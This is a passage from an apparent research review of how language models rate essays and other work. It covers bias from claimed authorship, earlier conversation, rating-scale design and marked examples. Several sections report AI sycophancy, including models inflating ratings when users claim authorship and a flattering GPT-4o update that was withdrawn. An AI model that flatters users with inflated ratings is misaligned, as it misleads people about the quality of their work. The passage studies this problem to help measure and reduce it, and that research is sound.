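Labels that name a third party seem to have smaller effects. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), attributing the same content to named people lowered average ratings by 0.07 to 0.15 points. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), three models' agreement scores for statements fell by 0.34 to 0.85 percent when the models were told that a language model had written them. The scores also fell slightly when the models were told that a person had. A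 gap between ratings for "I wrote this" and "someone else wrote this" could therefore come partly from models rating other people's work lower.

### Earlier messages in the conversation

Authors often ask for a rating after other messages, such as a first draft, a round of advice or an explanation of what the story means to them. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier material changes later grades. They had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course in three ways: each report separately, all in one conversation in alphabetical order, and all in one conversation in reverse order. They ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

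Both kinds of continuous conversation changed the grades by more than chance would explain, though the test doesn't show whether the grades rose or fell. The students' relative standing also changed. On a measure where 1 means that two sets of grades place students identically relative to one another, agreement between separate and alphabetical grading was only 0.37. Agreement between repeated runs of separate grading was at least 0.67, so random variation explains only part of the difference. Agreement between the two orders was 0.53, which suggests that a report's place in the queue affected its grade.

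Zhou and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that the history moved the grades away from the human ones. When Grok graded reports separately, its lowest fifth contained 42 percent of those that teaching assistants had graded B or below, compared with 33 and 25 percent when it graded in sequence. Those percentages fit counts of 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12.

The history in that experiment consisted of other students' reports. Kay and colleagues similarly put 50 essays in one chat and got higher, more compressed marks. An author's history is more personal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested how personal context affects 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before a message increased inappropriate agreement (agreeing when the model should have corrected or qualified the user's claim) by 7 percentage points. Earlier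 conversation that revealed a personality also increased it, even when the personality was someone else's. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced it, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

That experiment measured agreement, not ratings. Still, an author who revises a story and asks for a new rating in the same chat can't tell whether a rise from 7 to 8 is due to the revision or the earlier conversation. Rating both versions in fresh chats, with any stored profile switched off, would remove that doubt.

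### How training could reward generous ratings

Developers often train an assistant partly on preferences. People or automated judges compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If authors prefer a reply that gives their story an 8 to one that gives it a 6, the assistant can become more generous without anyone asking for that.

Naveed and Fain found that people rate a more critical assistant lower. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version told to put accuracy first averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the ordinary version, and also scored lower for respect and trust. In a separate test, the accuracy-first version kept 82 percent of its answers correct when a user insisted on something false, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version.

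The versions told to flatter got no better ratings than the ordinary one, so people may rate a blunt assistant lower without rating a more flattering one higher. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, and participants may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement. They were also discussing opinions, not receiving marks. When another 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on their emails, the final emails were about equally good in every group.

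Data from real preference training suggest a weaker effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between replies and calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. When users made valid claims about their own actions or work, the differences were 15.1, 11.5 and 3.1 points. Agreement is appropriate in those cases, but a model could learn from them to be positive about users' work in general.

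Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three models with published intermediate versions. Preference training raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The test closest to feedback on work measures how often a model validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing. On that test, the models scored 41 to 53 percent before training on example conversations and 75 to 84 percent after it. Preference training then left two of them slightly lower and one 4 points higher.

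The example conversations could themselves be sycophantic if people or earlier assistants wrote them to please. A developer who changed only the preference stage would probably leave much of the sycophancy in place. None of the three tests recorded a rating of a user's work, so preference training could affect ratings more than it affects agreement.

Approval seems to have mattered more in the best-known case. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because its replies had become too flattering. According to The Verge, OpenAI said it used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to shape the model's behaviour, and that with this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, notes that OpenAI's own guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. Users' votes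 on live replies measure approval more directly than the published data Yang and colleagues studied, which may be why the effect was so much more visible. The episode is evidence about flattering replies and doesn't show how many points the update added to a typical rating.

### What the developers' guidelines ask for

OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, call for honest feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* quotes the company as wanting its models to act as a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". A techyes news report gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to critique their work. ChatGPT should offer constructive criticism instead of saying that everything is great, and users shouldn't need a carefully engineered prompt to get it.

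Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) bases similar advice on the user's long-term interests. It asks Claude to avoid sycophancy, lists flattery among the things people often see as corrosive, and treats a user's wish to improve their abilities as a reason to help differently. A lenient 8 would therefore not help an author who wants to get better at writing.

Neither instruction determines the rating. An assistant can avoid empty praise, list a story's real faults and still give it an 8. But the guidelines do provide a clear test of impartial feedback. An assistant fails if it gives the same story a higher mark when the user claims to have written it and the request is otherwise unchanged.

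### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs one text, one rating scale and three requests that are identical except that they attribute the text to the user, a stranger or no one. Each request should be repeated many times, each time in a new conversation. *BASIL* (2025) uses a similar design for opinions, comparing a model's beliefs when the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's own.

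The table shows why all three requests are necessary. The numbers are invented averages for stories whose reference marks average 6.5 out of 10.

| Assistant | No author named | "A stranger wrote this" | "I wrote this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the user | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Penalises strangers | 6.5 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Lenient to everyone | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

A researcher who compared only the ratings of the user's work with those of the stranger's would find the same 0.8-point gap in the assistant that favours the user and the one that penalises strangers, although the second rates the user's work accurately. The assistant that is lenient to everyone shows no gap, even though it inflates the user's ratings as much as the first does.

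In a test of whether authorship affects ratings, the claimed authors should differ only in whether they are the user. "My nine-year-old wrote this" may change the standard the assistant applies, so a higher rating could reflect a reasonable reading of the request. The wording should also vary, since *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes 21 ways users present an opinion, including how confident they sound and how much is at stake. Adding "I really like it" to half of the requests for each claimed author would separate the effect of the user's hope for a high rating from the effect of authorship.

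Testing more stories is more useful than rerunning one story many times. Suppose repeated ratings of a story have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Ten runs of each request would estimate a label's effect on that story to within about ±0.6 points. Ten runs of each request on 100 stories would estimate the average effect to within about ±0.1, even if the true effect varied between stories with a standard deviation of 0.5.

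The stories should also cover the whole quality range and have reference marks, because authorship could compress the ratings as well as raise them. If "I wrote this" raised one story's rating from a deserved 3 to a 6 but left another's at a deserved 9, the average would rise and the gap between the two would shrink from six points to three. People who wrote the weakest stories would then get the most misleading ratings.

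## How the scale and the method of reading the score shape the result

A rating also depends on the range of numbers given in the prompt and the method used to get a single number from the model. Changing either can change the rating even when the essay, the model and the rest of the prompt stay the same.

### From a judgment to a digit

Before a model writes a score, it computes a probability for each score it could give, as it does for every other piece of its reply. The table gives invented probabilities for two essays.

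| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | .05 | .15 | .45 | .30 | .05 | 7.15 |
| Essay B | .15 | .35 | .45 | .05 | 0 | 6.40 |

Users normally see only one score. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks it. At a temperature of 0, it picks the most likely score, so both essays get a 7. At a temperature of 1, it draws each score at random according to its probability, so essay A gets a 7 in 45 percent of runs and an 8 or 9 in 35 percent. If each essay is rated once, B beats A 14 percent of the time and ties with it 28 percent of the time, although the model's probabilities clearly favour A.

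The weighted average uses the probabilities of all the scores. For essay A it is 5 × .05 + 6 × .15 + 7 × .45 + 8 × .30 + 9 × .05 = 7.15, and for essay B it is 6.40. This gap of 0.75 points disappears if each essay gets its most likely score, which is 7 for both. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that taking the most likely score loses information, because different sets of probabilities can produce the same score.

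*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) lists the probabilities ChatGPT gave each score when it was asked five times, in identical requests, to rate a piece of research from 1 to 4. ChatGPT answered 3 every time, but the probability of a 4 ranged from 8 to 18 percent, so the probability-weighted average varied slightly, from 3.08 to 3.18.

The extra detail in a probability-weighted average mostly reflects real differences in quality. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models judge pairs of chatbot answers for which the better answer was already known. The weighted average identified the better answer more accurately than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied in 17 percent of pairs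 in one collection. In those tied pairs, the weighted average was higher for the better answer about 72 percent of the time. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which scored companies' climate disclosures, also found that weighting by probability separated the stronger companies from the rest more clearly.

Asking for an explanation before the score removes much of this detail. In Wang and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 points with one. Once the model has written that an essay is "competent but unoriginal", only one or two scores fit, so the weighted average is close to the most likely score. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so their final probabilities may understate how much the rating could have varied.

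Repeating the whole request avoids this problem, because each run produces new reasoning. It also works in a chat window, which doesn't show probabilities. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) estimates the weighted average by sampling about 100 outputs for each item. For essay A, a single rating would typically differ from the weighted average by 0.9 points, the average of five ratings by 0.4, and the average of 100 ratings by 0.1.

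### Changing only the numbers on the scale

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rating expresses a fixed judgment, so that a 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 becomes an 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Only the numeric range changed. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions and requests from six test collections and rated its own answers on thirteen ranges. The researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and compared them with those from the 0-to-5 scale. The table shows some of the results.

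| Range | Change in average, open-ended requests | Change in average, mathematics | Ratings that moved more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | −4.1 | +0.3 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 100 | −4.1 | +1.3 | 10.7% |
| 0 to 1 | −2.5 | −0.8 | 15.6% |
| −5 to 2 | +0.6 | +1.7 | 13.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −9.1 | −1.3 | 19.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | −7.5 | −1.1 | 24.0% |

Across all twelve alternatives to the 0-to-5 scale, 14.2 percent of ratings moved by more than 10 points and 5.7 percent by more than 20. Some of these ratings might have moved even if the model had used the same scale twice. But results for the ordinary ranges suggest that this effect accounts for at most roughly 10 percent of ratings, so it can't explain the 24 percent for the range from 0.74 to 1.48. The range also mattered more for work that requires judgment. In a wider set of eight collections, an average of 19.9 percent of ratings moved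 by more than 10 points for tasks such as writing, compared with 11.8 percent for tasks with checkable answers.

On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score in 78.9 percent of cases. Many of the answers were correct solutions to mathematics problems, so this doesn't prove leniency. But the model was marking its own work, and when about four in five answers get full marks, the scores can't distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

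The strangest results came from ranges with unusual endpoints. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the model gave a 7.0 in 58.5 percent of cases, which converts to only 80 out of 100. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, its most common rating was 4.6, which converts to 90. Converted ratings differed from those on the 0-to-100 scale by more than 10 points in 81.5 percent of cases on the first range and 59.2 percent on the second. Only 14 to 16 percent differed that much on the equally narrow ranges 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 6 to 7, so narrowness wasn't the main reason. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model tends to give familiar numbers that don't line up with the top of the scale. That fits the 7.0s well but the 4.6s less well, since 4.6 is no more familiar than 4.7, and the researchers leave the underlying cause open.

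Telling the model to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer helped mainly where correctness was clear. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of mathematics ratings that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8 to 3.2 percent. For open-ended requests, it fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 percent.

The effect of changing the scale varied greatly among the seventeen models tested. When the scale changed from 0 to 5 to 0.74 to 1.48, 5.3 percent of Qwen3.7-Plus's ratings of science and mathematics answers moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7 percent of GPT-5.4's and 94.0 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. Yet when the Llama model rated one right answer and one wrong one, the right answer still had about an 89 percent chance of getting the higher rating, counting ties as half. A model that ranks work well on one scale can therefore give ratings that mean something different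 on another.

Changing the numbers on a scale can also make the ranking less accurate. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models with at most 14 billion parameters rate the coherence of news summaries on a five-point scale labelled 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. Llama 3.1 8B's rank correlation with the human marks was .31 with 1 to 5, .26 with 2 to 6 and .43 with 3 to 7. Qwen2.5 14B did best with 1 to 5, at .47, and fell to .31 with 2 to 6. Larger models may be less affected. But the result rules out a simple conversion of the ratings as a general remedy, because no formula can restore an order that the ratings have lost.

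### Scores that a model favours

A model can also favour particular scores on an ordinary scale. In the clearest case, a mock Thai bar exam, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had 26 models and three examiners mark the same 15 answers from 0 to 10, with half points allowed (*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*). Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nine answers a 3.5 and the other six a 7.5. Across all 150 answers in the exam, it also gave a few 1.5s and 5.5s.

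The usual checks would miss this. Haiku's average over the 150 answers was an ordinary 5.03. The standard deviation of its 15 ratings was about 2.0, higher than for two of the three examiners, so its ratings were not compressed. It also avoided the middle of the scale, the opposite of central tendency. Only a count of how often it used each score shows that it treated the 21-point scale almost as pass-or-fail.

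The rubric may have contributed to Haiku's use of only four scores. Markers had to choose a quality band and then a score within it, and the bands included 1 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 6 and 7 to 8. Haiku's scores are the midpoints of those bands: 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5. It may have chosen a band and then taken the middle, in which case the half points gave no information beyond the band itself. Other models with the same instructions used more of the available scores. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave the 15 answers six different scores between 4 and 9.

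Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the scores that five models tended to give when rating chatbot replies from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the replies a 5, GPT-4o tended to give 4s, and Mistral Small gave more 4s than the human markers did. The models rated the same replies, so these differences can't all reflect quality.

The researchers also replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals. This changed 16 to 23 percent of GPT-4o's individual ratings, but its overall distribution stayed much the same. The other models' distributions also changed little, except for the smallest model's. The models therefore seem to give certain scores so often mostly because of the verdicts they express, such as "good but not perfect", rather than because of the digits themselves.

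### What each choice repairs

The designer of a rating request can choose the number of categories, ask for one score or several, and decide how to turn the replies into a final rating. The table lists which problems each choice can fix.

| Choice | What it can repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer categories | Distinctions too fine for the model to make reliably | Offset, and more ties |
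| More categories or decimals | Ties, if the model uses the extra scores | Offset and favourite scores |
| Several scores, then a total | Ties and some random variation | Offset on each quality, and halo |
| Average of many runs | Random variation and many ties | Offset and most compression |
| Weighted average | Ties and the luck of a single draw | Offset and most compression |

Evidence on the best number of categories is mixed. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models and people agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the ranges 1 to 5, 0 to 9 and 1 to 100 in four small models and found none that was best overall. For translations from English to German, two models' ratings correlated most strongly with human marks on 0 to 9, one model's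 on 1 to 5 and one model's on 1 to 100. A designer could reasonably start with a familiar range such as 0 to 5 or 0 to 10 and test the alternatives on work that people have marked.

Offering more scores helps only if the model uses them. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 20 percent of pairs, up from 17 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B's ties fell from 35 to 24 percent. Decimals have the same limitation, as the Thai exam shows, and they make weighted averages harder to compute because a model usually writes 7.5 as several pieces of text, and a program has to combine their probabilities.

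Adding several scores gives a finer scale. Four qualities scored from 1 to 5 give 17 possible totals, and random errors partly cancel in the sum. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) asks about each aspect of a language learner's essay in a separate request and averages the possible scores from 0 to 9, weighted by their probabilities. Offsets cancel only if they point in opposite directions. If the model is one point too generous on each of the four qualities, the total is four points too high. Halo also reduces the benefit, because four scores that all follow one overall impression contain little more information than a single score.

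Averaging many runs is the simplest way to reduce random variation. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) averages the scores from five requests for each journal article because earlier studies found that this raises the correlation with experts' scores. It also reports that ChatGPT's individual scores on the four-point research scale are usually wrong and cluster heavily at 3, and that their useful information is in how they rank the articles. Averaging improves that ranking, but it does not make a score of 3.2 equivalent to a 3.2 from an expert.

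If essay A deserves a 5, its weighted average of 7.15 is more than two points too high, and averaging 100 runs would only estimate the same inflated score more precisely. Averaging also doesn't spread out scores that are bunched together. Sato and colleagues averaged ten ratings of each translation, and their instruction-following models still gave most translations about an 8 on the scale from 0 to 9.

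Raising the temperature increases the spread of single ratings, but mainly by adding randomness. In the same study, higher temperatures reduced bunching but did not reliably improve agreement with human marks.

A more ambitious remedy is to measure a model's preference for certain numbers and remove it. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five small models for random numbers within a rating scale. An unbiased model would give each number equal probability, but Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest number, Gemma favoured both ends, and Qwen and Mistral tended to choose 1. The researchers then raised the probability of underused scores and lowered that of overused ones when the models rated real work.

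Suppose a model asked for a random number from 5 to 9 gives 7 a probability of 40 percent and each other number 15 percent, when an even share would be 20 percent. The full correction multiplies the probability of a 7 by 20/40 and each of the others by 20/15, then rescales them to add up to 1. Essay A's probabilities become .07, .21, .23, .42 and .07. Its most likely score changes from 7 to 8, but its weighted average only rises from 7.15 to 7.21. In this case, the model's habit of choosing 7 had only a small effect on the weighted average.

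The correction worked unevenly. For judging how similar two sentences are, the models' average rank correlation with human marks rose from .62 to .72, but most of the gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from .07 to .47. For rating the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the average barely changed. Four of the five models gave most replies a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, but a general bias toward the number didn't cause this, because they rarely chose 3 as a random number. The correction therefore made a 3 even more likely.

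### Do models copy ratings from their training text?

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn skewed ratings from people's writing. That would explain why models still favour the same ratings when the scale changes from digits to letters, since people often judge things "good", whether they write that as a digit or a letter.

Sato and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, and it counts against the simplest version of this idea. They compared four models before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give replies people prefer. Before that training, the models had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, yet their ratings of translations were fairly varied. Afterwards, the ratings bunched around 8 on the scale from 0 to 9, and their distributions were similar for several language pairs whose human marks differed. The researchers also measured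 how sharply the ratings pile up, using a measure that is 0 for a bell curve. On English to German translations, it was 1.5 for the human marks, and the training raised it from 0.3 to 128 for Gemma and from 0.4 to 53 for Mistral.

However, the earlier versions of the models often followed instructions poorly. Some of the variety in their scores may have been random and hidden a preference for certain scores until the models understood the task. In most comparisons, the later versions agreed better with human marks despite the bunching. The text used in the later training may itself contain skewed ratings, and the developers have not published all of it. Bunching was weaker for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, which probably make up little of that text. This fits the idea that the later training causes the bunching, but the translations also differed in quality.

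The experiment with numeric ranges suggests that models don't simply repeat numbers they have seen. Hardly anyone rates work from −3.7 to 8.9, yet GPT-5-mini's converted averages on that scale were within 3 points of those on the 0-to-5 scale in all six collections. The model may have copied how favourable ratings tend to be. It may also have judged most of the answers correctly, since many deserved high marks.

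Other causes could produce similar ratings even if the scores in the training text were not skewed. Training on people's approval could favour generous replies, and an uncertain model may do best by staying near the average. Training might also make models repeat one acceptable answer, whether they are choosing a score, a joke or a name.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training copies of the same early model on different example conversations. One copy would see ratings that are mostly 4s out of 5, another mostly 2s, a third all five scores equally often, and a fourth no ratings. The scores would have to match the quality of the rated work less closely than usual, because otherwise the copies could learn the same standard from different samples of work. All four copies would then rate the same new essays. If models copy the ratings they see, the first copy should favour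 4s and the second 2s. If all four bunch around 4, the cause must be the earlier text or some other effect of the training. Having the early model rate the essays too, with several worked examples to make sure it understands the task, would help to tell those two apart.

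## Adding descriptions and marked examples to the prompt

A scale from 1 to 5 doesn't define what kind of work earns a 5. A prompt can define each score with a description of the work that earns it, with essays that people have already marked, or with both. Psychologists tried the same remedies with human raters decades earlier.

### What worked for human raters

Many rating forms label their scores with words such as "good" and "excellent", and the wording can shift the ratings. According to *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters*, the usual labels are more negative than people believe, which pushes ratings towards the high end of the scale. *Procedures in employment psychology* advises designers of five-point scales to make the second and fourth labels closer in meaning to the middle label than to the extremes. This spreads the ratings, presumably because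 a rater who hesitates to choose "excellent" will more readily choose "somewhat better than most".

Smith and Kendall (1963) replaced such labels with descriptions of behaviour. To build a scale this way, experts collect examples of good and bad performance and sort them by the quality each one shows. Other experts then sort the examples again, and the designers drop any that they often assign to a different quality. Finally, the experts rate how effective each remaining behaviour is, and the designers keep those that receive very similar ratings. The benefits were modest for so much work. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis concluded in a 1975 review that the method's main strength may lie in identifying the qualities to rate, rather than in the wording beside the numbers.

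Training the raters has better support. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer explains what performance at each level looks like, the trainees rate a practice case, and the trainer then gives them the experts' rating and the reasons for it. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined earlier studies of four kinds of training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) did the same with more than four times as many studies. Both found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. In the 2012 paper, the gain depended on how accuracy was measured, and was among the largest for a measure of how well ratings follow real differences between people. A later experiment, *Rater training*, found that practice ratings improved accuracy and that feedback on them increased the benefit.

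Most of this evidence comes from ratings of job performance. In a dissertation on two versions of frame-of-reference training, Raczynski (2014) trained 66 essay markers and noted that there is far less research on large-scale writing tests.

A different kind of training warns raters against suspicious patterns, such as giving nearly everyone a high mark. Stamovlis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, explains that this can replace one rating habit with another, and Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that it could make ratings less accurate. A rater who has learned to avoid high averages will mark down a good group as readily as an overrated one.

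Telling an assistant to "use the full scale" resembles the second kind of training, because it doesn't help the assistant decide which essays deserve the highest and lowest ratings. Descriptions and marked examples are closer to the first kind, although an ordinary prompt leaves out the practice and feedback.

### Replacing labels with observable features

The table rewrites one line of an imaginary rubric for school essays, on the use of evidence.

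| Score | Vague label | Observable features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | Gives opinions without facts, examples or quotations |
| 2 | Fair | Gives some evidence but never explains how it supports a claim |
| 3 | Good | Explains how evidence supports some of the main claims |
| 4 | Excellent | Explains how evidence supports every main claim |
| 5 | Outstanding | Meets the conditions for a 4 and also answers evidence against the essay's conclusion |

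This should help most at the ends of the scale. "Outstanding" implies a comparison with other essays, and an assistant that sees one essay at a time can always imagine a better one. With the rewritten line, an essay that meets the conditions gets a 5 even if it could be better, and an essay without evidence gets a 1 even if it reads pleasantly. Clear conditions also reduce uncertainty, so the assistant has less reason to stay near the average. The rubric can also list faults to ignore, such as the small slips that lowered the marks of strong essays in the study by Mathew and colleagues.

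*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers some support for this approach. Models' ratings were closest to human ratings when the description of a level referred to something visible in the text. They matched less well when the description seemed to require outside knowledge, such as how an essay compares with those of other people learning English. However, a general tendency to avoid top scores could also explain these results.

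Observable features can also mislead, because a formulaic essay may have all of them. If human markers give a 5 to essays that ignore opposing evidence, the rewritten line will make the assistant mark more severely than they do. A clearer rubric still needs testing against human marks. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without using human marks made models agree more with one another but did not make them agree more with people.

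*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompts for scoring essays. The model overused the middle score with every prompt, but did so least with a prompt that combined descriptions of the required evidence with marked examples. The more balanced distribution is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the right essays got the extreme scores.

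### Thirty marked clock drawings

The most detailed test of whether examples correct compression uses drawings. In the clock-drawing test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a trained person scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang and colleagues took 597 drawings from an American survey of people aged 65 and over. They used 100 drawings for each score from 1 to 5 and all 97 that scored 0.

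GPT-5 had an average error of 0.67 points, the smallest of four language models. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. It showed the same pattern on a separate collection of drawings from Thailand. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings that deserved one.

Any imperfect rater would show some of this compression, because a rater who misjudges a drawing that deserves a 5 can only rate it too low. An image-recognition network trained on tens of thousands of these drawings had an average error of 0.52. It rated 26 percent of the drawings too close to the middle of the scale, compared with 34 percent for GPT-5, so only part of GPT-5's compression is specific to language models.

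The researchers then tested two possible causes. The model may have lacked a clear idea of each score, so they added 30 marked drawings to the prompt, five for each score. Medical language may also have made the model cautious, so they tested whether removing it would help.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error | Correct among true 0s | Correct among true 5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
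| Descriptions and 30 marked drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Descriptions without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples more than doubled the share of the best drawings that correctly got a 5, but nearly half still got a lower score. The gain at the bottom of the scale was about six drawings and could be due to chance. Removing the medical terms made the ratings worse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that compression is an intrinsic tendency of these models rather than a product of the prompt. They point out that GPT-5 was able to give 5s, since it gave them to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one, which suggests that it couldn't tell the two groups apart by the human standard. A model that was merely reluctant to give 5s would still give them more often to the better drawings. Reluctance fits the results better at the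 bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only two that deserved a 1.

The wording of the scale may explain the difference. The descriptions between its two ends were "severely distorted", "moderately distorted", "mildly distorted" and "reasonably accurate". These describe degrees of distortion or accuracy but give no way to tell a "reasonably accurate" clock from an accurate one, which is the boundary where the examples helped most. The experiment therefore shows that 30 examples don't remove compression when the descriptions are vague, but it doesn't show what effect they would have alongside a list of visible features, such as whether all twelve numbers are present.

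The study shows that compression occurs with drawings as well as text, and that it can persist even when the prompt includes examples of every score. It is weaker evidence about how well examples would work for essays. A clock has a correct appearance, and a model can compare two drawings feature by feature, whereas two essays can earn the same mark for different reasons. Thirty essays would also make a very long prompt. On the other hand, some of GPT-5's mistakes may come from weak perception of images, which wouldn't affect essays.

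### Similar essays and a debate

In *MADRAG*, Keramati, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got larger gains on extreme scores with a system that chooses new examples for every essay. The system scores each quality, such as organisation, separately. One model writes a case for the essay's strengths, and a second replies with its weaknesses. A third model, the judge, sets the score using this debate and one marked essay for each possible score. The system picks the marked essays most similar to the one being scored, so that they differ from it mainly in quality.

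The researchers tested the parts separately on sets 7 and 8 of ASAP, the collection of American school essays. The table covers only cases where at least one human marker gave the lowest or highest score and shows the average distance from that score.

| System | Set 7 (2,474 cases) | Set 8 (67 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| One model scores all qualities | 1.52 | 1.39 |
| The same, with marked essays | 1.31 | 1.39 |
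| Each quality scored separately | 1.56 | 1.23 |
| Separately, with debate | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Separately, with marked essays | 1.14 | 0.83 |
| Separately, with both | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Set 7 scores each quality from 0 to 3. A marker who gave each of these essays a 1 or a 2 by tossing a coin would have an average error of 1.5, and the single model did no better. When the system scored qualities separately, adding marked essays cut the error by about 0.4 points, with or without the debate. The debate cut it by less than 0.2. On set 8 the debate didn't reduce the error at all, though 67 cases are too few to be sure.

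Testing only extreme cases favours a system that gives extreme scores even to ordinary essays. Agreement across whole collections is a better measure, and it also improved. For organisation in set 7, kappa rose from .33 with the single model to .64 with the full system. But adding the debate to the marked essays lowered kappa for ideas from .56 to .43 and for spelling and grammar from .35 to .26. These figures come from single runs of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model.

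The debate also introduced errors. Keramati and colleagues examined 173 ratings that were clearly wrong even though the human markers roughly agreed. The system scored too low in 146 of them. In 56, the judge adopted the debaters' view without checking it against the essay. In another 46, it treated the placeholders that hide names and dates as the pupil's own mistakes. Misleading examples were the main cause in only 12. A second round of debate made the system much worse, cutting kappa for organisation in set 7 from .64 to .24. For most users, it looks worth retrieving marked essays but not adding a debate.

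### Which examples to show

A fixed set of examples is simpler and can still help. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) gave a model 12 marked essays, two for each of six scores, and kappa rose by 26.5 percent. The benefit was greatest for middle and upper scores. The model gave a 4 to 61 percent of the essays that deserved one, up from 43 percent.

Adding more examples can bias the ratings. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), Llama models tended to rate interview answers too high. Giving them one low, one medium and one high example raised kappa on one question from .22 to .36, but with four or more examples, the ratings drifted towards the score of the last one. Using only high or only low examples also did worse, because high ones reinforced the leniency and low ones didn't show what a top answer looked like. GPT-5 benefited from 30 example clock drawings, so the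 useful number probably depends on the model.

Examples near the boundary between two scores may be particularly informative, since a clear 2 and a clear 5 do little to show where a 3 becomes a 4. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which a few boundary examples substantially improved how well models followed a rubric.

Marked examples can reduce a model's average error without improving its judgment. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, they cut the average error on the physics essays from Durham from about 13 points to about 3. But the models' marks became less spread out than the human marks, and their ranking of the essays still bore almost no relation to the human ranking. The models may have learned only which marks were usual. If human marks have a standard deviation of 4 points,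 giving every essay the average mark produces an average error of only 3.2, so the fall in error is not evidence of better judgment. The human markers barely agreed on these essays, so the poor match in ranking may not be due to the models.

### How much of the rubric to include

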